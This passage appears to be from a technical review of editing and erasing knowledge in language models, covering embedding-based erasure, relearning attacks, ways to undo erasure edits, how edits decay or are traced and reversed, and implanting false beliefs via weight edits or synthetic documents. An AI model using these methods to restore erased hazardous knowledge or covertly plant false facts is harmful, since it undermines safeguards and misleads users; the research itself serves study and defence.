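The main experiments cover 18 subjects. Some are entities, such as Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland, and others are broad topics, such as golf and cannabis. For each subject, the model answers 50 questions in two formats. In one it chooses from four options, where guessing gives 25%, and in the other it writes its own answer. A typical question asks for Harry Potter's middle name (James). Another 50 questions cover similar subjects, such as the wizard in Tolkien's books who is famous for fireworks.

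Two controls edit the same tokens as EMBER. One replaces each embedding with the average over the whole vocabulary. The other adds random noise, scaled to the size of EMBER's edit to that token and with its own tuned strength. These are the results for Llama:

| Edit | Subject, multiple choice | Subject, written | Similar subjects, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 67.1% | 92.4% |
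| EMBER | 45.8% | 35.8% | 85.4% |
| Averaging | 69.6% | 40.9% | 88.4% |
| Noise | 76.9% | 47.4% | 90.6% |

EMBER erases far more knowledge than either control, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Suslik and colleagues conclude that an edit needs the right direction as well as the right tokens, and the comparison with noise supports this conclusion.

The averaging result fits less well with the idea that EMBER works by removing knowledge from the embeddings. Averaging deletes everything specific to the edited tokens, including whatever their embeddings held about Harry Potter, yet Llama still answers 69.6% of the questions correctly. It presumably relies on the other words in the question, the answer options and the knowledge in its layers. EMBER can't remove more from those embeddings than averaging does, so the further drop to 45.8% probably happens because the reversed feature gives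 the later layers wrong information, which is closer to obfuscation than to removal.

EMBER's advantage over averaging is also smaller when the models write their own answers than when they answer multiple-choice questions. It shrinks to 5 points in Llama, and from 13 points to 4 in Gemma.

### Relearning

The stronger case for editing embeddings comes from combining EMBER with methods that change the layers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced one of these, RMU. It trains the model to replace its hidden states on unwanted text with a fixed random vector, while keeping its hidden states on other text close to the originals. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) writes the loss as

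L = average of ‖h_forget − c u‖² + α × average of ‖h_retain − h_original‖²

where u is the random direction, c its size, and α the weight on preserving other knowledge. Dang, Pham and colleagues show that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, make a narrower change. They use SAEs to find features that are active more often and more strongly on the unwanted text than on related harmless text. They then train a LoRA adapter that suppresses those features on the unwanted text and leaves hidden states on the harmless text mostly unchanged.

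Suslik and colleagues add a third method, SNMF, which applies a similar factorisation to the activity of MLP neurons. It removes the selected directions from both MLP matrices, editing fewer than 5% of the neurons in Llama. Their full method consists of SNMF and EMBER.

For the relearning test, they fine-tuned all of the erased model's weights for two passes over a small set of paragraphs about the subject. The paragraphs left out direct answers to the test questions. These are the results for Llama:

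| Method | Multiple choice | After relearning | Written | Similar subjects, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 4.2% | 44.9% |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 8.1% | 56.4% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 43.4% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 10.8% | 56.0% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 6.7% | 56.1% |

A test without relearning can be misleading. RMU reduced Llama's accuracy to the level of guessing, but a little training on related text restored most of the lost accuracy. Adding EMBER lowered Llama's accuracy after relearning by 23 points for RMU and 24 for CRISP, and the full method ended only 10 points above chance. The gains were smaller in Gemma, where adding EMBER lowered accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP. The full method reached about 44%, no better than CRISP with EMBER.

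With EMBER added, erasure was less effective on written answers. The share of correct answers about the erased subject roughly doubled for both RMU and CRISP in Llama. In Gemma, it rose from 7.3% to 12.0% for RMU and from 2.1% to 10.1% for CRISP. Answers about similar subjects also improved, by as much as 27 points for CRISP in Gemma. A likely reason is that Suslik and colleagues chose each method's settings to balance erasure against other abilities on multiple-choice questions. When EMBER does part of the erasing, gentler changes to the layers can give the best balance.

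Low scores on written answers are weak evidence of erasure. When Suslik and colleagues tuned CRISP for written answers on eight of the subjects, Llama wrote the correct answer only 13.8% of the time but picked it out of four options 61.0% of the time.

A smaller comparison, on five subjects with five random seeds, suggests that leaving the embeddings alone is only part of the reason RMU and CRISP fail. After relearning, Llama scored 67.9% with RMU, 74.2% with CRISP and 52.6% with EMBER alone, which doesn't change the layers. Like RMU and CRISP, SNMF alone leaves the embeddings unchanged, but Llama scored only 54.2% with it, so the way a method changes the layers matters as well. Suslik and colleagues suggest that methods which locate features and edit them directly resist relearning better than those based on fine-tuning.

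*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most erasure methods mainly change the largest components of a model's internal representations, which relearning easily restores. This alternative explanation doesn't involve the embeddings. Models edited with the paper's own method, which targets the smaller components, recover less knowledge after relearning.

The relearning test may also favour EMBER. Deeb and Roger warn that such tests are hard to interpret when a method makes fine-tuning slower or more difficult. EMBER may do this by pushing an embedding far from its original position, since two passes at a low learning rate (0.00005) can probably move it back only slightly. But paragraphs about Harry Potter could help a model guess some answers even if the knowledge had gone, which would make every method look worse.

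### What happens to Prince Harry?

EMBER edited between 31 and 86 tokens per subject in Gemma and between 22 and 174 in Llama, at most 0.136% of the vocabulary. To see how this affected other uses of those tokens, Suslik and colleagues had a language model write, for each token, a prompt unrelated to the erased subject, then compared the answers before and after the edit.

After the full method erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model requested more context when asked for the main character in Harry Potter, and it no longer recognised Hermione. It still correctly described Prince Harry as the Duke of Sussex and could discuss the Roman emperor Septimius Severus, who shares a name with Severus Snape. This is much more selective than changing everything about the token "Harry", but the full method also edits the MLP layers, so these results can't be attributed to EMBER alone.

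Incoherent answers were concentrated among tokens that are much more common on the subject's Wikipedia page than elsewhere. That does little harm for a word like "Hogwarts", but some of these tokens are ordinary words. After the full method erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could describe the scent of a rose, but it explained "romance" as a style of music and fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic movie. After CRISP and EMBER together erased Halloween from Gemma, the model explained the letter "a" when asked what a ghost is.

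Methods that don't change the embeddings cause similar failures. With RMU, Gemma got stuck repeating itself when asked who Rowling is. This damage barely affects scores on general tests. Adding EMBER lowered the average score for fluency and following instructions by at most 0.05 on a scale that goes up to 2, presumably because few of the test prompts contain an edited word.

### Ways around the edit

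EMBER changes only the input embeddings, because in early experiments even small changes to the unembedding matrix severely damaged the model's writing. This creates a weakness in models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma. The developer has to store the edited input rows separately from the output rows, so anyone with the weights can copy the unedited output rows over them and undo the edit exactly. Ordinary relearning did not undo the edit this way in Gemma, but a deliberate attacker could. Suslik and colleagues point out that most modern models do not tie their embeddings, but many small open ones do.

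The averaging control suggests that an attacker could also recover accuracy by replacing the edited rows with the average embedding. This would work on untied models too. In a Llama model edited by EMBER alone, it would produce almost exactly the model in that control, raising accuracy from 45.8% to about 69.6%. The attacker would need to find the edited rows, but strong edits may make them unusually long and therefore easier to find. It is unclear how much accuracy the attack would recover when another method has also edited the layers.

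**Other languages.** EMBER uses only English sentences, so its edit doesn't cover tokens that express the same subject in another language. A French text that mentions "Hogwarts" would probably still trigger the edit, but a Russian text in Cyrillic would not. Erasure methods that edit the layers have a similar problem. According to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), forgetting in English usually transfers poorly to other languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers 174 combinations of language and script, found that knowledge erased in one language remained accessible in many others. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction. In an example from *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), erasing a fact in French affected the model's English answer more than erasing it in English affected the French answer.

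**Names without tokens of their own.** Harry Potter is a favourable case because the series has many distinctive names with their own tokens. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may be a poor target for narrow or rare subjects. The Eiffel Tower would be difficult in Llama-2 because most of the tokens in its name would probably appear in the 300 general sentences, so EMBER would leave them unchanged.

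## Do stored edits survive later training?

Relearning tests are designed to bring erased knowledge back, but most later training is unrelated to the edit. Stored edits usually weaken during such training too. The loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole effect, depending on the model, the editing method and the training. However, the one study that measured the weights found that the edit was still in them. When the new answer fades, the old one often doesn't come back.

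### What fine-tuning does to edited facts

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, inserted 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into a model with MEMIT or AlphaEdit and then fine-tuned it on 170,000 commonsense questions. For the fine-tuning they used LoRA, DoRA (a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately), or full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. They tested more than 200 combinations of model, facts, editing method and training.

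One of the largest losses was in Llama-2 7B with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, where efficacy on zsRE fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA. The answers in zsRE are true, and the unedited model already got many of them right, scoring 45.6% before LoRA and 46.9% after. Compared with those baselines, the edits lost more than nine-tenths of their benefit.

On CounterFact, where the new objects are false, efficacy for the same number of edits fell from 99.1% to 52.4% after later training. The unedited model scored only 11%, so nearly half of the edits' effect remained. CounterFact is also the easier test of efficacy.

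Later training can also make edits more effective. Full fine-tuning raised the efficacy of 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL from 77.85% to 81.22% on zsRE. The same training lowered the unedited model's score from 32.8% to 18.0%, so the gain didn't come from a general improvement on these questions. But fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the efficacy of the same 1,000 edits to 43.5%.

Cheng and colleagues give examples in both directions:

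| Prompt | Original answer | Edit target | After editing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toko Yasuda's instrument | guitar | piano | piano | piano |
| Where Laurent Cars worked | Paris | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
| Where *Savdhaan India @ 11* was created | India | Poland | Poland | India |
| Native language of Symeon of Polotsk | Russian | French | Russian | French |

In the last row, the edit failed at first and took effect only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits last longer when the new object is a common word, such as "piano" or "English", than when it is a rare one, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. They base this on examples they examined by hand, so it is more of a hypothesis than a result.

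They also conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA or DoRA. Efficacy fell by an average of 38% with full fine-tuning, 29% with LoRA and 30% with DoRA. The difference is mostly due to Llama-2, which full fine-tuning seems to have damaged more generally. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama-2's zsRE efficacy fell to 24%, far below its score before any editing. On CounterFact, its efficacy, generalisation and specificity all ended between 48% and 55%, close to guessing.

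In GPT-J, full fine-tuning removed fewer edits than LoRA, but the model also learned less from it. Without edits, GPT-J averaged 37% on the eight commonsense tests after full fine-tuning and 64% after LoRA. A fair comparison would require training with each method until the models had learned the new task equally well. Edits also interfered with the training, as edited models did worse on the commonsense tests than unedited ones in 122 of 144 cases.

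Cheng and colleagues tracked individual edits with a flip ratio, the share of edits for which the new object was more probable than the old one before fine-tuning but not afterwards. In GPT-J, it reached 25.27% when 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE were followed by LoRA. Some of the ratios can't be right. For 10,000 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, they report a flip ratio of 22.39%, but efficacy fell only from 99.1% to 94.3%, so at most 5.7% of the edits can have flipped. A few scores also repeat exactly between conditions that should differ. The general pattern of decay is clear enough, but individual figures may be unreliable.

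### Are AlphaEdit's edits more fragile?

Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning removes AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's. Their CounterFact results for LoRA support this for Llama-2, but not in general:

| Model | Edits | MEMIT, before | MEMIT, after | AlphaEdit, before | AlphaEdit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
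| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 97% | 83% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-2 XL | 10,000 | 79.2% | 62.1% | 92.9% | 53.9% |
| Llama-2 | 100 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 66% |
| Llama-2 | 10,000 | 87.0% | 70.2% | 87.4% | 37.9% |

In GPT-J, both methods' edits survived almost intact on this test. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's edits were more durable than the other method's at 100 edits but less durable at 10,000.

AlphaEdit's losses may occur because it writes only along directions that the model's existing facts hardly use, so each edit responds to just a small part of the entity's key. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the Eiffel Tower's key was (0.95, 0.32, 0), and AlphaEdit used only the 0.32. If later training changes the layers below the edit so that the 0.32 falls to 0.22, AlphaEdit's shift shrinks to 69% of its intended size. An update weighted by C, as in ROME and MEMIT, also responds to the 0.95, so it keeps 84%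 of its size.

The same small change in the key would therefore do more harm to an AlphaEdit edit. This doesn't explain why GPT-J's edits survived so well. Perhaps training moved its keys less, but the study didn't measure them.

### Edited facts and facts from the original training

Fine-tuning normally causes some forgetting, so the decay of edits is more informative when compared with the decay of ordinary knowledge. Wen and Zhang compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the model had learned in pretraining. They chose high-confidence facts, and the two groups shared no subjects, relations or objects.

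In one study, researchers edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which uses a separately trained network to compute the weight change. Most edited models contained one new fact, but the MEMIT models contained ten. The researchers then trained the models on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions. They removed any training text that shared keywords with the test prompts, so the training couldn't directly contradict an edit. Each run stopped when the model reached a fixed score on the new task.

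The edited facts generally faded more than the pretrained ones. A smaller experiment on Llama 3 8B, with training on instructions, gave these results:

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The pretrained facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% when the model was edited, and later training hardly changed that. This drop is surprisingly large for a single edit, and it was about the same for every editing method, so part of it may come from how the test counts answers. MALMEN's edits fell from 100% to 81.5% during fine-tuning, so they too lost more at that stage than the pretrained facts did.

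MALMEN's good result is also hard to interpret because MALMEN edited the last six layers, while ROME and the single-layer fine-tuning edited early ones. Its edits may have lasted because of the method or because of the layers it edited.

The type of training text also mattered. ROME's edits did badly on web text, film reviews and instructions, but they survived best of all when the training text consisted of short factual statements like those used for editing. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to a particular format. They also note that a pretrained fact appears in many wordings during training and is probably stored across many layers, whereas an edit usually starts from one wording and changes one or a few layers.

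A very high probability doesn't protect an edit. GPT-2 XL originally gave "Microsoft" a probability of 26% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. ROME changed the answer to "Apple" and raised its probability to 99%. The model then trained on web text:

| Passes through the training text | Apple | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | Apple |
| 0.4 | 29.7% | Apple |
| 0.8 | 12.6% | Intel (18.3%) |
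| 1.2 | 4.9% | Intel (17.0%) |
| 2 | below 8% | Intel (24.7%) |

"Microsoft" never returned to the top three. For most of the 50 edits, the model likewise ended up with a third answer of the same kind, as when its answer for Laurent Cars changed from Philadelphia to London. When the edit is meant to correct an outdated fact, this is worse than reverting to the old answer, because the new answer may never have been true.

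### Does freezing the edited layers protect an edit?

Wen and Zhang found that leaving the edited layers out of later training helps preserve edits. In one experiment on GPT-2 XL, they edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers above a threshold. The higher the threshold, the more edited facts survived. When they trained only the layers after layer 40 of 48, the model retained edited facts as well as it retained pretrained ones. In another experiment, they edited layer 10 and trained five consecutive layers at a time. Retention was lowest when those five layers were centred on layer 10.

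Cheng and colleagues report the opposite. In Llama-2 with AlphaEdit, they found that training only the non-edited layers removed more edits than training all of them. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wen and Zhang | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2 7B, with a check on GPT-J |
| Edits in each model | 1 | 100 or 1,000 |
| Edited layers | 1 or 10 | 4 to 8 in Llama-2, 3 to 8 in GPT-J |
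| Layers trained | Only those above a threshold, or five at a time | All except the edited ones |
| End of training | At a fixed score on the new task | After 2 or 3 passes through the data |

How well an edit survives could depend heavily on which layers later training changes. An edit in layer 4 is triggered by a key for its entity that layers 0 to 3 help compute. If training changes those layers, the key changes too, and the edit may respond less strongly even though its own weights are the same. In the threshold experiment, every layer up to and including the edited one stayed fixed, so the edited layer received and returned exactly the same key and value as before.

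The stopping rules are a less likely explanation. When Wen and Zhang trained only the late layers, the edits survived even though the model needed more passes to reach the required score, which would give an edit more time to fade.

But much of the conflict appears to come from a copying error. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues gives efficacy after training all of Llama-2's layers as 98.00% for 100 edits and 90.55% for 1,000. Those are exactly the scores that their main results list for GPT-2 XL with the same editing and training methods, and the accompanying generalisation and specificity scores match as well. The main results give much lower scores for Llama-2 itself:

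| Layers trained with DoRA | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given in the comparison | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| All, from the main results for Llama-2 | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Non-edited layers only | 72.0% | 60.3% |

In Llama-2's own scores, training only the non-edited layers preserves more edits than training all layers, which agrees with Wen and Zhang. However, the benefit is small, and many edits still fail.

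The check on GPT-J doesn't seem to contain this error, and it gives the freezing strategy less support. With 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE, efficacy was 89.9% after training all layers, 86.4% after training only the non-edited layers and 95.8% after training only the edited ones. With 100 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, efficacy stayed at 100% whichever layers were trained. The MEMIT result would make sense if changing the keys does more harm than changing the edited weights, but the differences amount to only a few edits.

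The safest approach on this evidence is to freeze every layer up to the last edited one. This limits what the model can learn afterwards and becomes impractical if the edits are in late layers. An owner who controls both steps can avoid the problem by editing after fine-tuning.

### The effect can fade while the edit stays in the weights

Fine-tuning could weaken an edit by reversing the change to the weights, or by leaving that change in place and offsetting its effect. Glass and colleagues tested this with their brevity edit, which shortens a model's answers. They fine-tuned all the weights of each edited model in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 262,000 example answers. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training favours the high-scoring ones.

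The table gives the average length of answers in tokens:

| Model | Unedited | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

Glass and colleagues measure how much of the edit's effect survives by dividing the shortening that remains after training by the original shortening. The average after supervised fine-tuning was 73%, but no model was close to it. The three Llama models kept the whole effect or gave even shorter answers, Qwen3 kept 29%, and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen3's percentage is a little misleading because its answers were short to begin with, and training lengthened them by only about 10 tokens.

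After reinforcement learning, the average was 103%, so the edit survived fully. Answers averaged 59.4 tokens with the edit and 95.9 after the same training without it, so the training alone didn't produce the brevity. There is no such control for supervised fine-tuning, so some of the Llama models' brevity may come from the examples they trained on. Reinforcement learning also used different data and a learning rate ten times lower, so these results don't show that it generally preserves edits better than supervised fine-tuning.

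A second edit, to a safety-related behaviour, lost more of its effect than the brevity edit did after supervised fine-tuning, but it lost very little after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues attribute the larger loss under fine-tuning to the training data, which contained some examples that opposed the safety-related edit but few that encouraged long answers. An entity edit would presumably be more likely to weaken if the later training text mentioned the old fact.

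To find out whether training had undone the edits, they compared two changes to the weights. If E is the change made by the edit and U is the change made by later training, then

share reversed = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two changes entry by entry and adds up the results. If training exactly cancels the edit, U equals −E and the share is 1. If the two changes are perpendicular, the share is 0.

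The largest share in any of the 20 runs was 0.79%. The share averaged 0.04% for the brevity edit after supervised fine-tuning, even though SOLAR's answers had returned to their original length. Training changed the weights 1.65 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but these changes did not cancel the edit.

Unrelated changes to millions of weights are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a value near zero is not very surprising. Still, the result rules out the simplest explanation for why the effect fades, which is that training restores the old weights. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models develop other ways to produce the old behaviour, but they didn't identify any. An edit can be intact in the weights and no longer work, so the owner has to test the model's answers again after training.

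Neither of the two studies of edited facts included this measurement, but the Windows Mobile example fits the same pattern. If training had subtracted the edit, the model should have gone back to answering "Microsoft", and it did not.

### Finding and reversing an edit on purpose

Attempts to reverse edits suggest that ROME does not erase the previous knowledge. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* recovered the original answer in most cases by deleting the largest pieces of the edited matrix, which would be impossible if the model no longer contained that answer. Wen and Zhang instead take the absence of the old answer as a sign that ROME erases the knowledge.

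*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different method. It describes a single sparse mask that switches off a small part of the model and reverses more than 70% of edits, including edits to facts not used to find the mask. The mask works mainly by removing excessive attention, and it leaves intact the MLP pathways that still encode the original fact. On this account, methods like ROME stop the model from retrieving a stored fact rather than replacing it. Ordinary fine-tuning can apparently weaken the new answer without removing whatever blocks the old one.

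Applying the mask during editing also lowered the edit success rate from 98% to 38%. A model's owner might therefore use it to protect the model from tampering, although the study did not test newer editing methods such as AlphaEdit.

A person who suspects tampering may first want to know what the edit says. Youssef and colleagues developed a method called EditScope that infers the new object from the edited matrix alone, without knowing the prompt. It works as follows:

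1. **Make example edits.** The researcher edits 600 copies of the model, each with a different known fact, and keeps the edited matrices.
2. **Use a meaningless input.** The model always receives the same five new tokens with random embeddings, so the text gives no clue about the fact.
3. **Train one layer.** The researcher inserts one edited matrix at a time and trains the other weights in a single layer until the model outputs the object planted in that matrix.
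4. **Insert the suspicious matrix.** The trained model then names the object it finds there.

For ROME edits, EditScope identified the correct object in 99% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Qwen2.5 7B. Its accuracy was still between 87% and 99.7% on kinds of facts absent from its training. Youssef and colleagues attribute this accuracy mostly to overfitting, because ROME makes the new object far more probable than necessary. An editor that stops earlier, as KLOD does, might therefore make the object harder to identify.

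EditScope needs hundreds of example edits to the same model, which are easiest to make with a clean copy, though it doesn't need the original version of the suspicious matrix. It also identifies only the object of an edit. It can show that somebody planted "Rome", which narrows the search a good deal, but not that the edit concerns the Eiffel Tower.

Reversing an edit can also require deleting more than one piece of the matrix. When Youssef and colleagues deleted only the largest piece, the original answer returned in 87% of cases for GPT-2 XL but just 5% for Llama 3. The best result for Llama 3 came from deleting 15 pieces. The researchers ran their main tests on freshly edited models, so the results don't show whether an edit is as easy to trace or reverse after months of further training.

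### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a finished model, rounding its weights to a small number of levels to save memory. Editing and quantisation are commonly used together. According to *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), most compression techniques require the owner to decompress a model before editing it and recompress it afterwards.

Rounding could destroy a small edit. *CACHE-UK* (2026), which concerns edits to models that are already quantised, gives the distance between levels as

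q = R / (2ᵇ − 1)

where R is the range of the weights and b is the number of bits. For weights between −1 and 1, q is about 0.008 with 8 bits and 0.13 with 4. If a weight already lies on one of the 4-bit levels, adding 0.05 and rounding again gives back the original value, so the edit disappears.

The outcome is less clear when the owner edits a full-precision model and then quantises it, because most weights lie between levels before rounding. After adding 0.05, some weights still round to the same level, but others pass the halfway point and round to the next level, 0.13 away. Across millions of weights, a small edit can partly survive, with added noise.

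There is little direct evidence, and it comes from related problems. *CACHE-UK* reports that existing editors succeeded on nearly all edited prompts in 4-bit models but on only 12% to 22% of paraphrases. *LadderEdit* (2026) stores edits as separate LoRA matrices. Rounding those matrices, but not the model itself, to 8 bits lowered the average score for 2,000 zsRE edits in Llama 3 8B only from 0.94 to 0.93.

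In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), a study of erasure, quantising the model after the change caused only a small loss, mostly at 4 bits. Glass and colleagues cite another study in which quantisation restored erased knowledge, but they did not test quantisation on their own edits. These results do not show whether a fact written by ROME or MEMIT survives later quantisation to 4 bits.

### Edits to input embeddings

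None of the three fine-tuning studies tests edits to an entity's input embedding. Cheng and colleagues and Wen and Zhang edited the layers, and Glass and colleagues excluded the input embeddings from their weight measurements. The closest evidence is EMBER's relearning test, where erasures that also changed the embeddings held up better than those that changed only the layers. However, that test involved removing knowledge rather than adding a new fact.

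Judging by how training works, the edited row itself would often survive. In a model with untied embeddings, the row for "Hogwarts" receives a training signal only when "Hogwarts" appears in the text. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at each step, but with the settings Glass and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning, this would shrink an unused row by at most about 0.01%. LoRA usually doesn't change the embedding matrix.

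Edits to tied embeddings are more exposed to later training because every step adjusts the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which moves the edited row a little even if the entity never appears. SWEA's vectors would be safe from this because they are in a separate table.

But the model's answer can change even if the edited vector doesn't. SWEA fits its vectors to the layers as they are at the time of the edit, and later training changes those layers. An edit to San Francisco could therefore remain unchanged in the table and still lose its effect, much as SOLAR's answers grew long again even though the brevity edit was almost intact.

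## What else changes when an entity is edited?

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change the country that the model gives for it, but not its height or its architect. With existing methods, the edited model often repeats the new fact without using it in related answers, and facts about the tower that should stay the same often change. Thousands of successive edits can also ruin a model's general abilities, although methods from 2025 and 2026 allow many more edits before this happens.

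### Facts that should change with the edit

RippleEdits, the test set from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, contains edits for 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular entities. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six tests then check what else the model writes:

| Test | Question | Correct answer after the edit |
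|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
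| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The scores cover only successful edits, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary facts, so missing facts can't explain a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues ran five of the tests on GPT-J with the random facts. They left out the preservation test because it had no questions for any of their remaining edits.

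| Test | ROME | MEMIT | SWEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Compositionality I | 52% | 47% | 54% |
| Compositionality II | 24% | 25% | 63% |
| Subject aliasing | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Average | 56% | 53% | 64% |

Nearly all of SWEA's lead over ROME comes from compositionality II, which is odd. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't need to contain the name "Prince", and without the name SWEA adds nothing to the input, so the model should answer as if it had not been edited. Li and colleagues take the score as a sign of better reasoning, but some of the questions may contain the edited name. In Llama-2, SWEA scored only 37% on this test, and its average of 60% was hardly better than MEMIT's 59%.

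Popular entities are harder, probably because more facts depend on each edit. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random facts and 5.5% for popular entities. Newer methods haven't solved this. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits to popular entities. AlphaEdit scored 21% on logical generalisation, and AlphaEdit, MEMIT and the paper's own method all scored zero on compositionality II.

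When an edit fails to carry over, the model doesn't usually give its old answer. Of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, 20.5% were the original answer. In 45%, the model avoided answering, for example by writing "unknown", and the rest were other wrong answers or irrelevant.

The same model does much better if the prompt begins "Imagine that" and states the new fact. On random facts, LLaMA averaged 82.5% this way and 48.7% with ROME. So the model can make many of these inferences, but it makes them less reliably when the new fact is edited into its weights than when it is stated in the prompt.

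Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, found much the same for entities that a model had never seen. One multiple-choice question tests whether a model that has learned that *Dracula* is a horror serial predicts that it scares people. GPT-2 XL answered 32.9% of such questions correctly without help, 54.3% after a ROME edit, and 64.1% with a definition in the prompt. The gap was wider on real sentences from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning GPT-Neo on the definition lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, from 38.8 to 36.8, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5.

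### Reversing the question

After a ROME edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model places it there as long as the prompt includes its name. But when prompted for Rome's famous tower, the model writes about the Colosseum, and with other prompts it still puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Similarly, after an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model still outputs French if the prompt identifies her only through one of her films.

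A prompt about Rome never produces the key for "Eiffel Tower", so the edited weights have little effect. Making the model name the tower when asked about Rome would take a second edit, with Rome as the subject. SWEA, which matches names, has the same limitation.

It isn't always clear what else should change after an edit. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it doesn't specify whether Paris has another famous tower or whether Gustave Eiffel worked in Italy, so somebody has to decide.

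### Why edited facts stay isolated

Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *STEAM*, looked for an explanation inside edited models. They took 1,000 CounterFact edits, such as one that moves the Eiffel Tower to London, and collected facts the model already knew about the same object, such as that the Thames flows through London. They then compared the hidden states for the edited and known facts at the point where the model predicts "London".

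The known facts followed similar paths through the layers, but from the middle layers onwards the edited fact took a different path. The probability of the answer rose gradually from layer to layer for known facts, while for edited facts it jumped in the middle layers and soon levelled off. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the edit creates a shortcut to the new word that bypasses the model's normal way of recalling facts. Part of the jump may come from ROME's tendency to overfit the new answer.

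Their remedy, STEAM, adds a term to the loss that ROME minimises when it looks for the new value:

L = L_NLL + L_KL + λ × average of [1 − cos(h, φ)]

The first two terms come from ROME and make the new object likely while limiting other changes. In the third term, h is the hidden state for the edited fact and φ is the average hidden state for known facts with the same object. The average runs over layers 13 to 17, and λ is 5. The third term is small when the model represents the edited fact much as it represents known facts whose object is London.

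STEAM moved the edited fact's path closer to those of the known facts, but the practical gains were modest. On questions that require reasoning with the edited fact, adding STEAM to ROME raised the score from 32.4% to 37.0% in GPT-J, from 45.4% to 47.4% in Qwen2 and from 42.8% to 45.9% in Llama 3. The largest gain, with the corrected version of ROME in Llama 3, was 5.7 points. Isolation in the middle layers may be one reason edited facts don't spread, but these results suggest it isn't the main one.

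### How deeply can a false fact be implanted?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared weight editing with two other ways of implanting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 24 false statements, ranging from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each statement, they prepared a multi-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description answers many questions about that world that a one-sentence edit leaves unanswered.

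For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each statement and kept the best. For weight editing, they split the description into single claims and applied AlphaEdit to each one. For fine-tuning, they used LoRA to train the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web texts and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the statement is true.

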